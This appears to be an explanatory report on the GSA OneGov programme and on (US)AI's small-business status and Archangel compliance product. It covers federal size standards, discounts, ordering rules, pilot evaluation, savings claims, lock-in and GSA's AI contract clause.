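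## What counts as a small business, and where small firms stand in OneGov

In federal purchasing, a company can have tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue, or several hundred employees, and still legally qualify as a small business. The status is useful to (US)AI because agencies have targets for buying from small firms and can reserve some purchases for them.

### How the government decides that a firm is small

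The Small Business Administration (SBA) sets a size limit for each industry code in the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). For each purchase, the contracting officer picks the code that best describes what the agency is buying, and that code determines the limit. A company can therefore qualify as small for one purchase but not for another.

In August 2022, for example, the State Department (2022) asked small firms to bid on a year of support for its Kofax document-processing software. It classified the work under code 541519, "other computer related services", which then had a limit of $30 million in annual revenue. The SBA raised that limit to $34 million in December 2022 to account for inflation. It also set limits of $40 million for data processing and web hosting, and $47 million for software publishing. In August 2025 it proposed raising many of its revenue limits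 again, so the current limits may be higher.

The SBA averages a firm's revenue over its last five completed financial years, so one very good year doesn't usually end its small status. Some industries have a limit on employees instead. Under an exception in code 541519, companies that resell IT products along with services such as installation can qualify with up to 150 employees, whatever their revenue. A reseller that handles hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of other companies' software can therefore be a small business.

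The SBA also counts the revenue and employees of a firm's affiliates, which are companies that control the firm, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A software company with $5 million in revenue isn't small if a company with $500 million owns it. This rule can be a problem for start-ups with venture capital, because an investor can have control without a majority stake, for instance through a right to block ordinary business decisions.

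A firm certifies its own size when it registers for federal contracts. Nobody checks these figures beforehand, but a firm that knowingly lies faces penalties. A losing bidder or the contracting officer can challenge the claim, and the SBA then investigates. On a Schedule contract, a firm generally keeps the status it had when it made its offer, but it must certify again after a merger or sale and before each five-year extension.

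### Is (US)AI small?

Federal records support the claim that United Solutions, the company behind the (US)AI name, is a small business, but they do not give its revenue. NITAAC lists the firm as a small business on two NIH contracts. The contract numbers date from fiscal 2019 and 2020, so the listing is weak evidence of the firm's size today.

NITAAC also lists the firm under 8(a), an SBA programme that helps disadvantaged business owners win federal contracts, sometimes without competition. The listing seems out of date, because HigherGov records that the firm left the programme in October 2022 after ten years. Still, the SBA reviews 8(a) firms every year, so until then the firm's small status did not rest only on its own claim.

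More recent evidence comes from the State Department, the firm's largest customer. In September 2025 the department placed a one-year order worth up to $4.4 million for "Archangel High Side", according to HigherGov's *19AQMM22A0245-19AQMM25F7312* (2025), a copy of the federal award record. "High side" is government slang for classified networks. The department reserved the order for small businesses under code 541519 and recorded United Solutions as small.

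A rough calculation also suggests that United Solutions is below the $34 million limit. By Sweetspot's count, agencies have committed about $60 million to the firm in total. Even if the firm had received all of that within five years, it would average $12 million a year. The firm may have other income, since its *Attachment F-A1- Labor Rate Schedule* gives hourly rates it proposed for a Maryland state consulting contract, but it would need more than $22 million a year from such work to exceed the limit.

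HigherGov links the firm's registration to a parent entity, which could mean the firm has affiliates, but the parent has the same name and the record shows no larger owner.

The State Department placed its order under a Schedule contract that United Solutions appears to hold itself, so at least one agency was buying Archangel directly a year before the October 2026 OneGov contract. The new parts of the OneGov contract were a discount and terms that GSA had negotiated for other agencies too. The department classified its order as IT support labour, not software, so some of the $4.4 million may have paid for people's time, whereas the OneGov discount covers licences and pilots.

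### OneGov's four tiers

In December 2025 GSA explained how it was deciding which makers to approach first. It sorted them by annual federal spending on their products and by how many of the 24 largest departments and agencies used them:

| Tier | Annual federal spending | Major agencies using the products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than $500 million | All 24 |
| 2 | $200 million to $500 million | At least 18 |
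| 3 | $50 million to $200 million | At least 10 |
| 4 | $10 million to $50 million | At least 5 |

All four tiers cover makers of FedRAMP-authorised cloud software and exclude software that runs on an agency's own computers. GSA said it was focusing on Tier 1 and was still working out when to approach companies below Tier 4.

The tiers were probably a guide to priorities, not a strict entry test. Perplexity had signed its agreement a month earlier, and a three-year-old company was unlikely to have more than $500 million a year in federal sales already.

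(US)AI seems to have been below even Tier 4. Its $60 million in federal awards is a total over many years, and its known Archangel order was worth less than half the $10 million minimum. Its known customers also seem to come from too few agencies. NIH and the CDC are both part of HHS, and CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so with State and GSA they represent only four of the 24 major agencies. The five FedRAMP authorisations for its platform might include one from another major agency.

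GSA had promised to post more information for smaller companies on its OneGov site. By August 2026 the site's entry instructions included neither the tiers nor a timeline. GSA told makers to read the "OEM Engagement Package", a guide to the requirements, and to confirm that they could maintain a Schedule contract. GSA may have dropped the tiers, or it may still use them to choose which companies to approach. The October contract shows that a company of (US)AI's size could join OneGov by then, but that contract may have been an exception.

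### How a maker submits an offer

A maker doesn't have to wait for GSA to approach it. In December 2025 GSA described a procedure for any maker that wanted to propose a limited-time offer:

1. The maker reads the engagement package to see whether it is eligible. It can also fill in a questionnaire to hear about later opportunities.
2. It prepares a short company overview, a list of the main products it already sells to the government, and its proposed prices or discounts.
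3. It enters the code of every discounted product in a spreadsheet, and submits this with the other documents and GSA's offer form.
4. GSA assesses the offer, the maker's existing government contracts and its compliance with federal cybersecurity standards.
5. If GSA selects the maker, the two sides discuss what an agreement could look like.

Four of GSA's seven criteria for the assessment concern the discount itself. The discount should apply to individual products, be open to all customers on new or existing orders, at least match every discount already available, and produce savings that are easy to understand. A small maker can meet these criteria as well as a large one if it can afford the price cut.

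GSA also wants offers to last until at least September 30, 2027, and ideally until the end of the current administration in January 2029. CORAS's offer ends on the minimum date, and (US)AI's runs a year longer. (US)AI also meets GSA's criterion of a direct relationship with the vendor.

The seventh criterion, relevance, is probably the hardest for a small firm. GSA asks for "currently available, broadly used products and services", and a firm with a handful of agency customers can't easily show that its product is broadly used. GSA has not publicly explained how (US)AI met this criterion. It may have given weight to the type of product, since every agency has to document its cybersecurity.

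A maker without a Schedule contract can still take part through another company that holds one, according to GSA's FAQ. This is easier for a small maker, but it involves a reseller, which GSA hopes to avoid.

### Was (US)AI really the first?

An earlier deal would disprove the "first" in Konkel's headline only if the vendor was small and also held the contract itself.

CORAS, which joined OneGov in July 2026, is an obvious candidate, but neither GSA's announcement nor Washington Technology's report describes it as a small business. GSA said agencies could get the discount through the Schedule but did not name the contract holder. GSA had put the word "direct" in its headline about Perplexity, and would probably have done the same for CORAS if that contract were direct. CORAS therefore probably sold through a reseller, in which case its size doesn't matter to the claim.

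Perplexity is a harder case because its contract was clearly direct. Investors valued the company at about $20 billion in 2025, but the SBA measures size by revenue or number of employees, not valuation. The limit for web search portals is 1,000 employees. If Perplexity registered under that industry code, it may well have qualified as a small business in November 2025, and (US)AI would then be the second small business with a direct OneGov contract. ID.me probably also holds its own contract, but it is less likely to qualify as small, given its $1 billion deal with the Treasury Department.

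GSA may also have signed a small vendor without announcing it. But GSA can check the size that each of its contractors has certified, so if the claim came from GSA, it is probably right. The claim is narrow in any case, since small firms have held Schedule contracts for decades, and United Solutions was apparently one of them before it joined OneGov.

### Do orders from (US)AI count towards small-business goals?

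Congress has set a goal for small businesses to receive at least 23% of the money the government spends on prime contracts. A prime contract is between the government and a seller, unlike a subcontract between the seller and another company. The SBA agrees on a separate target with each agency and grades the results every year.

Orders placed with (US)AI should count towards agencies' small-business goals, as long as the firm is small under the code that applies to the work. According to guidance on GSA's website in 2009, agencies could credit Schedule orders towards those goals, and they still can.

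What counts is the size of the company that receives the order, and the size of the software's maker makes no difference. Suppose an agency spends $100,000 on licences:

| Maker of the software | Company that receives the order | Amount that counts as small-business spending |
|---|---|---|
| (US)AI | (US)AI | $100,000 |
| (US)AI | Carahsoft | $0 |
| Microsoft | A small reseller | $100,000 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | $0 |

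A direct contract with (US)AI therefore helps an agency meet its small-business goal, while one with Microsoft makes the goal harder to reach. Most OneGov spending is likely to go to products from large makers. If GSA moves those makers to direct contracts, agencies will lose the credit they now get for buying through small resellers, and a few orders for Archangel will not make up for it.

The government also has a goal for small disadvantaged businesses, meaning small firms whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. The firm certifies itself as one in the registration it renewed in April 2026, according to HigherGov's copy, so an order could count towards both goals. But agencies now have less reason to seek out such businesses, because in 2025 the SBA cut this goal to 5%, the legal minimum, from the 15% that the Biden administration had planned.

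### Changes to small-business preferences

Agencies meet their goals partly through set-asides, purchases that only small firms may compete for. Under the "rule of two", a contracting officer generally must set a purchase aside if at least two capable small firms are likely to bid at fair prices.

The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation since 2025. The new version of part 19, which covers small businesses, came out that September. It kept the rule of two for new contracts but let contracting officers decide whether to set aside orders under existing contracts with several vendors. Schedule orders already worked this way, so the change makes little direct difference to (US)AI.

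The indirect effect could be larger. The rule of two applies when an agency holds its own competition for a new contract, but a set-aside is optional when the agency places an order under a GSA contract. OneGov and the 2025 executive order on consolidating procurement encourage agencies to buy through GSA's contracts, so more purchases may fall outside the rule even though its wording has hardly changed.

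Contracting officers can still choose a set-aside, as the State Department did for its 2025 Archangel order. HigherGov lists only one bid for that order, which is unsurprising because the department had asked for a product by name. The set-aside therefore protected (US)AI from very little competition.

In its answers to common questions, GSA mentions two other changes. Programmes that take account of race or gender have faced a series of court challenges, and the offices in each agency that promote buying from small and disadvantaged firms have had their duties reduced. In one such court case, a federal court in Tennessee ruled in 2023 that the SBA could not presume that members of certain minority groups were disadvantaged when admitting them to 8(a). GSA maintains that neither change affects its commitment to small businesses.

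(US)AI had already left 8(a), so it could no longer win new contracts through that programme. Agencies also have fewer officials looking for small suppliers, so a place in OneGov may be worth more to the firm than it would have been a few years ago.

### What small resellers could lose

GSA acknowledges that "disruption to small business participation" is one of the most common worries about OneGov. Small resellers have the most reason to worry. A reseller that sells $100,000 of a large maker's licences at a 6% mark-up earns $6,000, which it loses if the agency buys directly from the maker.

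A reseller can earn less even when it keeps the order. If a 70% discount cuts the price of an order of licences from $100,000 to $30,000, a reseller that earns 6% of the price makes $1,800 instead of $6,000. It would have to sell more than three times as many licences to earn what it did before.

GSA replies that makers will still hire small firms for related services, and that those firms will spend less time on repetitive contracting and more on skilled work. This is plausible for resellers with their own engineers but less reassuring for those that mainly process orders.

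GSA also promises to require makers with direct contracts to show "meaningful subcontracting and partnering opportunities with small businesses", but it doesn't define "meaningful" or set a minimum share. Large contractors already have to file plans for subcontracting to small firms, but a company that sells commercial products can file one plan for its whole business. A software maker could therefore meet its targets partly by hiring small marketing agencies or cleaning firms, which wouldn't help the reseller that lost the order.

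Even a reseller that gets work as a subcontractor no longer deals with the agency as the main contractor, and it may find it harder to build the track record that agencies look for when they award later contracts.

GSA's answers include no figures on how much business small resellers have gained or lost. Most OneGov vendors had not moved to direct contracts by late 2026, so any losses from that change are probably still to come. Resellers' accounts should already show the effect of lower prices.

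### What small makers could gain

The case for OneGov for small makers is that a single negotiation with GSA gives them a price and terms they can offer to every agency. A firm with a few salespeople can't negotiate separately with dozens of contracting offices the way Microsoft can. GSA also plans to use a vendor's ordinary commercial terms wherever possible, partly because small firms may not have the staff to handle special government requirements.

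GSA has not emphasized this argument. It claims that OneGov lowers barriers for "partners and integrators, including small businesses", and in its answers it describes small firms almost entirely as companies that help deliver someone else's product. (US)AI, by contrast, is a small firm with its own product and its own contract.

(US)AI is unusual for a small software maker because it already had long federal experience, a FedRAMP authorisation and, apparently, a Schedule contract. A start-up would have to obtain the authorisation and the contract first, which can take years and a lot of money. So far, (US)AI's deal is good evidence that OneGov is open to an established small contractor, but little evidence of a newcomer's chances.

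A small maker that gets into OneGov also has to compete with much larger ones. Tenable, a cybersecurity company whose products overlap with Archangel's, offered 65% off its cloud security software on GSA's August 2026 listing, and Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for the first year. Large companies can recover the cost of such discounts from their commercial customers or from later renewals. (US)AI appears to sell mostly to governments, so it has fewer full-price sales to make up for the discounted ones.

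## What the discounts and pilots are worth to an agency

A discount saves an agency money only if the agency would otherwise have paid more. (US)AI's discount rates are not public, and even a published percentage would not show how much an agency saves, because vendors can take the same percentage off different starting prices.

### A discount from what?

The list price is what a maker charges a customer who doesn't negotiate. The Schedule price is the price in the seller's GSA contract, and it is usually lower. An agency may pay even less if it negotiated its last order.

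Suppose a year of licences has a list price of $100,000 and a Schedule price of $85,000, and one agency has negotiated its own price down to $70,000. These numbers are invented. A 40% discount could then mean any of the following:

| 40% off | New price | Saving for this agency |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $60,000 | $10,000 (14%) |
| Schedule price | $51,000 | $19,000 (27%) |
| The agency's current price | $42,000 | $28,000 (40%) |

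An agency that had been paying the full list price would save $40,000 in the first case. A 25% discount off list would not help the agency in the example, because it already pays less than $75,000. GSA wants OneGov offers to at least match every existing discount, which should prevent this, but it is unclear whether GSA knows every price that agencies have negotiated on their own.

In its August 2026 listing, GSA described ServiceNow's discount as a reduction from "list price" and Adobe's as a reduction from "standard pricing". It gave no starting price for CORAS, Tenable or Palo Alto Networks. Many of the percentages were maximums, so a buyer could get a smaller discount on a particular product. GSA advertised savings of 70% to 90% at the top of the page, but seven of the 22 offers below had a maximum discount under 70%.

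### How an agency places an order

Agencies must follow the ordinary Schedule ordering rules even for OneGov products. Since November 3, 2025, FAR Subpart 8.4 has referred buyers to GSA's Subpart 538.71 for the details, according to National Law Review. The rules could change again because the FAR rewrite behind them is still at the proposal stage, as the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* indicates.

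An order for a OneGov product now goes roughly like this:

1. The agency finds the offer on GSA's public listing, or emails GSA for help in choosing one.
2. It downloads the discount sheet, which has the latest details of each agreement and instructions for claiming the discount. Only authenticated government users can open the sheet, so it may well include (US)AI terms that outsiders can't see.
3. It compares products or asks for quotes.
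4. It picks the contractor that offers the best value, records enough to support the decision, and notifies the losing bidders. If a loser asks within three days, the agency must briefly explain its choice.
5. It checks that the government hasn't barred the contractor, and places the order.

How much comparison the third step requires depends on the size of the order. Up to the micro-purchase threshold, which *Key GSA FAR & Acquisition Requirements* gives as $15,000, the agency can order from any Schedule contractor that meets its need. Between that amount and the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000, an agency that wants a clearly defined subscription at a fixed price can review information on three or more contractors without requesting quotes. If the work needs a written description, the agency must post a request on eBuy, GSA's online system for quotes, or send one to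 at least three contractors.

For larger orders, the agency must use eBuy or approach enough contractors to expect three quotes. It must also tell them how it will choose.

These rules come from GSA's *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, which also limits when an agency can request a product by name. An agency can't insist on Archangel just because it is cheap. The agency must have market research showing that similar products would not meet its needs, even if modified.

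An agency can place a "logical follow-on" order worth more than $350,000 without competition, but only if it competed the earlier Schedule order. A $10,000 pilot bought from the first suitable contractor probably wouldn't meet that condition. An agency that might want to make a large purchase later should therefore compete the pilot, even if it doesn't have to, or expect to compete the later purchase.

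GSA has also simplified ordering. Calhoun and Tekus (2026) told contractors in *Updates to MAS Ordering Procedures* that agencies no longer need evaluation plans or scores for Schedule orders. Agencies also don't have to decide whether a Schedule price is fair, because GSA did that when it awarded the contract. This saves time, but a contracting officer could accept a OneGov discount without comparing the discounted price with what the agency already pays. Asking for a lower price before ordering carries little risk for the officer.

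### How other vendors' offers compare

The published offers closest in subject to (US)AI's are from CORAS and two cybersecurity companies, Tenable and Palo Alto Networks. The chatbot makers' offers are less similar, but they show what can happen when a low introductory price ends.

| Product | Published price or discount | End date |
|---|---|---|
| CORAS GARY Insight | 80% off | September 30, 2027 |
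| CORAS GARY Execute | 40% off | September 30, 2027 |
| Tenable Cloud Security | 65% off | March 31, 2027 |
| Palo Alto Networks, selected products | Up to 60% off | January 31, 2028 |
| OpenAI models | 50% off usage | December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic models | 40% off usage | January 31, 2029 |
| Google Gemini for Government | 47 cents per agency | February 28, 2027 |

CORAS gives its larger discount on the product that does less. GARY Insight, which produces reports and dashboards, is 80% off, while GARY Execute, which has agents that carry out whole workflows, is 40% off. An agency might start with Insight and later find that it needs Execute, at the smaller discount. If (US)AI also discounts its products at different rates, an agency would need to know the rate for Archangel, and for each module if the firm sells them separately.

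GSA did not mention CORAS's 90-day pilots in its announcement of the deal, and its public listing has no price for them. A pilot could be free or cost as much as three months of licences.

A later end date, like (US)AI's, helps an agency plan its budget and leaves time to run a pilot before buying, but it doesn't make up for a small discount.

### What happened when the $1 offers ended

OpenAI's $1-per-agency offer, which GSA (2025) announced in August 2025, ended on September 30, 2026. The half-price usage deal that replaced it has no minimum order.

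If an agency's 5,000 employees each use $20 worth of ChatGPT a month at the normal price, the 50% discount cuts its annual bill from $1.2 million to $600,000. The agency would have paid $1 the year before. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). The fee would have added $900,000 a year to this agency's bill.

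Anthropic's $1 offer and Google's 47-cent offer were also due to end on September 30. Anthropic extended its offer to October 31, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). It then replaced the offer with the 40% discount on usage. Like OpenAI's new deal, Anthropic's is open to state, local and tribal governments, according to *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026).

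Google has kept its introductory price so far. In September it extended the offer to November 15, and it later extended it to February 28, 2027. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the second extension appeared on GSA's website on November 17, two days after the offer had expired. An agency planning its 2027 budget in September would have had trouble predicting that one of the three prices would stay the same while the other two rose steeply.

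Usage pricing also makes bills harder to predict. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, added that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost. (US)AI sells licences, which are normally easier to budget for unless the price depends on how many systems or log records the software processes.

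### A pilot, two discounted years and a renewal

Here is a hypothetical example, with invented prices, of how an agency might use a discount like (US)AI's. A compliance product has a list price of $100,000 a year and a 50% OneGov discount. A rival product costs $70,000 a year with no discount.

The agency pays $10,000 for a three-month pilot of the discounted product, starting in January 2027. It then orders a year of licences in April 2027 and another in April 2028. The second order runs until March 2029, six months after the offer ends, so the example assumes that an order placed before the deadline keeps the discounted price for the full year. After that the agency pays the list price.

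| | Discounted product | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $10,000 | $0 |
| First year | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Second year | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Total after two years | $110,000 | $140,000 |
| Third year | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Total after three years | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Fourth year | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Total after four years | $310,000 | $280,000 |

The discounted product has cost $30,000 less than its rival after two years, the same after three, and $30,000 more after four. Suppose the agency could switch to the rival after the second year, but moving the records and retraining staff would cost $40,000. Switching would then cost $110,000 in the third year, against $100,000 for staying. An agency that looks only at next year's budget would stay, but over the third and fourth years together, switching would cost $180,000 and staying $200,000.

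In this example, the agency would save more by negotiating the renewal price than by getting a larger initial discount. Raising the initial discount from 50% to 60% would save it $20,000 over the first two years. A 20% discount on renewals would save $40,000 over the next two years and make the product $10,000 cheaper than the rival over all four.

Renewal at the full list price is a cautious assumption, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered agencies some discount after their first OneGov prices ended, and GSA is pressing vendors for extensions. But (US)AI has made no public promise about its prices after September 2028, so an agency should ask for one before it places its first order, while it can still easily choose another product.

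Agencies that expect to order repeatedly can also set up a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement with one or more Schedule contractors. The agency must review the agreement every year and record whether it is still the best value and whether the contractor could offer a lower price. With that review, the agency would at least have to consider the rival before the discount ended.

### What a pilot should measure

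A pilot is useful if its results could change the agency's mind. The agency should decide before the pilot starts what result would be too poor to justify a purchase. Otherwise, staff who have spent three months setting up the software may find reasons to keep it.

In *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), Anthropic reported that Utah piloted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 34 developers in 10 state agencies, and that 71% of them reported saving at least 20 hours over four weeks. That is about 24 people saving an average of five hours a week or more, which would be a large gain. But the developers estimated the savings themselves, and Anthropic did not mention a comparison group or whether the quality of the code changed. The results suggest that the developers found the tool helpful, but they are weak evidence of how much time it saved.

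An agency could test Archangel more strictly, because much of its work has answers that a person can check. Staff could test the monitoring by turning off multi-factor login on ten test accounts without telling the people who run the pilot. They could then count how many of the accounts the software found, how long it took, and how many false alarms it raised in the same period. An experienced assessor could test the labelling by matching a set of documents to controls without seeing the software's answers, then comparing the two sets of matches.

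An agency needs to check a fairly large sample of the drafted statements. If the software wrote a statement for each of FedRAMP High's roughly 400 controls and ten were wrong, a random check of 20 would miss all ten about 60% of the time, while a check of 100 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. Reading 100 statements takes a while, but the agency will have to rely on the other 300 without reading them.

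The agency should also measure total staff time, including time spent correcting drafts and connecting systems. If staff time costs $80 an hour, an invented figure, a licence discounted to $50,000 has to save 625 hours a year to pay for itself, and at the list price of $100,000 it has to save 1,250. A product that saves 800 hours a year would be worth buying at the discounted price but not at the list price, so the agency should judge the pilot against both.

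Ideally, the agency would run a rival product on the same material, because a pilot of one product can show that it works but not that it is the best available. The agency has to compare products for most purchases anyway, and it would learn much more from a direct test than from two sets of marketing claims.

### GSA's savings totals

GSA's estimate of OneGov's total savings rose from $1.1 billion in April 2026 to more than $1.8 billion in late October. It was $1.2 billion in mid-July, when Edwards (2026), in *Mike Lynch*, reported the deputy administrator's plans to expand the programme, and over $1.6 billion by August 14, according to Robles.

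The total therefore grew by about $100 million in the three months to mid-July and by about $400 million in the following four weeks. Agencies may have placed some very large orders that summer, GSA may have changed how it counts, or the July figure may already have been out of date. GSA's announcements don't include enough detail to tell.

The September total of $1.68 billion in savings included about $1.4 billion from AI agreements, which GSA said had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That comes to about $400 per employee. GSA did not explain how it calculated the savings, and no independent audit is readily available.

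The choice of method could greatly change the estimated savings on products that cost almost nothing. Suppose an agency pays $1 in total for a chatbot for 1,000 employees, and the list price is $300 per employee. Measured against the list price, the agency saves $299,999. If it would otherwise have bought only 100 licences, it saves $29,999. If it would have bought none, it spends an extra dollar. Its employees may still benefit from the chatbot, but that benefit is not a budget saving.

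Most of the total comes from AI agreements, and the best-known of those began with prices close to zero, so the total probably overstates how much less agencies are spending. GSA could give a more informative picture by publishing how many licences agencies ordered, what they paid, and what they had paid before for similar products.

Forecasts of future savings have a similar problem. Anthropic says its new agreement will save the government an estimated $1 billion. If that figure comes from a 40% discount on list prices, buyers would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude and pay $1.5 billion for it, and the saving would grow as they spent more.

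### Does OneGov create lock-in?

Critics of the cheap AI offers worry about lock-in, in which a customer keeps a product mainly because leaving would cost too much. They fear that agencies will build their work around a tool while it is nearly free and then have to pay whatever the vendor later charges. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, ProPublica's Dudley (2026) compared the offers to the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and presented those upgrades as a warning. Wilkinson described agencies as already dependent on promotional prices.

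GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. It argues that agencies can still choose the products that suit them, that it sets up the agreements competitively, and that makers, their partners and sellers bidding for individual orders still compete. Laura Stanton said GSA launched the AI deals because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

GSA is right that agencies are legally free to leave, but that doesn't address the critics' main concern, the cost of leaving. In the hypothetical example above, the agency compared products fairly every year and still had a reason to stay with the more expensive one.

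How much this matters depends on the kind of software. Chatbots are fairly easy to replace, and some agencies use several. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has kept access to four AI tools (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). If one becomes too expensive, staff can use another. But the Department of Health and Human Services announced in October that it planned to buy Claude models without competition. A department can have good reasons to prefer one product, so this doesn't prove lock-in, but it shows that discounts on several chatbots don't guarantee competition for each order.

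Compliance software is harder to leave. After two years, Archangel could hold an agency's evidence, its control scores, hundreds of written statements and the links between them. An agency that could take only the text would have to rebuild the links in the new product. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes OSCAL, a standard file format for these records that different products can read. Before it depends on Archangel, an agency could use the pilot to estimate how much work switching would take by exporting its records in OSCAL and loading them into a rival product.

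## Which rules apply to AI bought under OneGov

GSA's contract terms for AI bind the company that sells it, and memoranda from the White House budget office bind the agency that uses it. GSA posted the contract terms on September 28, 2026, less than four weeks before Konkel reported (US)AI's OneGov deal.

### What GSA's AI clause requires

The terms are in a single contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which changes the agency's purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent after another round of public comment.

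The clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools with an LLM inside and similar products, as long as the LLM is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. It doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI. Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those users accept with a click, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

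The clause protects the files an agency uploads and also "government usage context", which it defines as records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works or let someone infer what it is doing out of public view. A log showing that an agency asked about the same software flaw 40 times in one night would probably qualify. Companies that provide hosting, support or security may see only the government data they need for the contract work. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the data and everything derived from it, including copies, search indexes and any model weights adjusted using it. The contractor must also document the deletion in writing (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*).

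The contractor must also give the agency a summary of the system's recorded steps, including which model it sent a request to and which sources it consulted. If the contractor finds that a change has made the model materially less truthful, more biased or less well guarded, it must tell the government within seven days. Before replacing a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. These requirements are weaker when another company controls the model. The contractor then has five business days to pass on that company's notice, and must do its best to provide the successor once it is available.

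"Unbiased AI" refers to a July 2025 executive order that allows agencies to buy only models that follow a set of "unbiased AI principles". The final clause leaves out the list of principles. It calls for reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective when users want facts, and requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty. The contractor must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

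The rules on foreign and open-source AI depend on how much a developer publishes. A "fully open" model comes with its code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. An "open-weight" model comes with the weights but not the training code and data. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements on to the developers of fully open models or other open-source components. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which include many of the best-known downloadable models.

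The main contractor is responsible for all of this, even when subcontractors do the work. It must use its best efforts to vet them, keep evidence that they comply, and report a material violation within 72 hours. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's share of the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25% of the order's value, or $12,500 on a $50,000 order.

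### How the clause changed

GSA published the first widely discussed draft on March 6, 2026. It applied to all "artificial intelligence capabilities", and GSA intended to add it to every existing and new Schedule contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft would have banned foreign AI, including foreign open-source components. It would also have stopped products from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of its next Schedule update.

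The June draft was narrower, covering only LLMs that process government data. It also dropped a licence that would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It directed contractors to "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies that no foreign government could force to hand over data, rather than banning foreign models. It also allowed "incidental" foreign components, such as open-source ones (Holland & Knight, 2026).

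GSA received more than 75 comments on this version. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft worried about open models and models made by third parties. Nvidia objected that the draft placed duties on the publisher of an open model, which might never see government data. Palantir, which builds platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything those models do. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no authority to issue it for the whole government.

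Each argument is reasonable on its own, but if GSA had fully accepted both, agencies might have had nobody to hold responsible when an open model failed. GSA mostly sided with Nvidia. The publisher of an open model now has no duties if it doesn't handle government data, and the platform remains responsible to the agency.

| Issue | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts in which an LLM will process government data | Purchases in which the LLM is also a material feature |
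| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on built-in partisan judgments | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Subcontractors | Duties depend on a company's role, such as developer or operator | Duties apply only if the company handles government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The first change addresses a complaint from the Coalition for Government Procurement, which argued in August that "processed by" an LLM was too vague a test (CGP 2026). The new definition of government usage context closely follows a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. The change in the last row favors the government, which can now suspend a model without pointing to a performance problem.

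GSA also gave companies little time to prepare. The Professional Services Council, another trade association, had asked for a phased timeline (PSC, 2026), but the clause became mandatory three weeks after GSA posted it. However, a firm that lacks a required capability when it wins the contract can offer a temporary substitute while it makes its best efforts to build that capability.

Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less satisfied. She supported testing models for bias but worried that officials could cite "unsolicited ideological content" to reject a vendor whose content they disliked. The clause doesn't appear to give contractors a clear way to tell in advance what would fail such a test.

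### Does the clause bind (US)AI?

No public document contains the answer. Konkel's report appeared four days after the clause became mandatory, but its date doesn't show when the parties signed the contract, or whether they signed a new one.

If GSA awarded a new contract on or after October 19, it should contain the clause. If GSA awarded it a few weeks earlier, or added the OneGov discount to a contract that (US)AI already held, the contracting officer could have included the clause but didn't have to. GSA may well have used an existing contract, because the firm appears to have had a Schedule contract since at least 2025.

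The difference may not have mattered for long. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on November 6, in an update called Refresh 34. Inside Government Contracts (2025) explains that GSA extends such updates to existing contracts through a "mass modification", which gives all Schedule contractors the same new terms. If GSA kept to that plan and (US)AI's contract is on the Schedule, the contract probably now includes the clause.

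Archangel would also have to be a type of product the clause covers. It probably is, because it drafts compliance statements and Carahsoft says it has agents, but Carahsoft doesn't name its models or say they are LLMs. A module that only sorts text with an older kind of machine learning might fall outside the clause.

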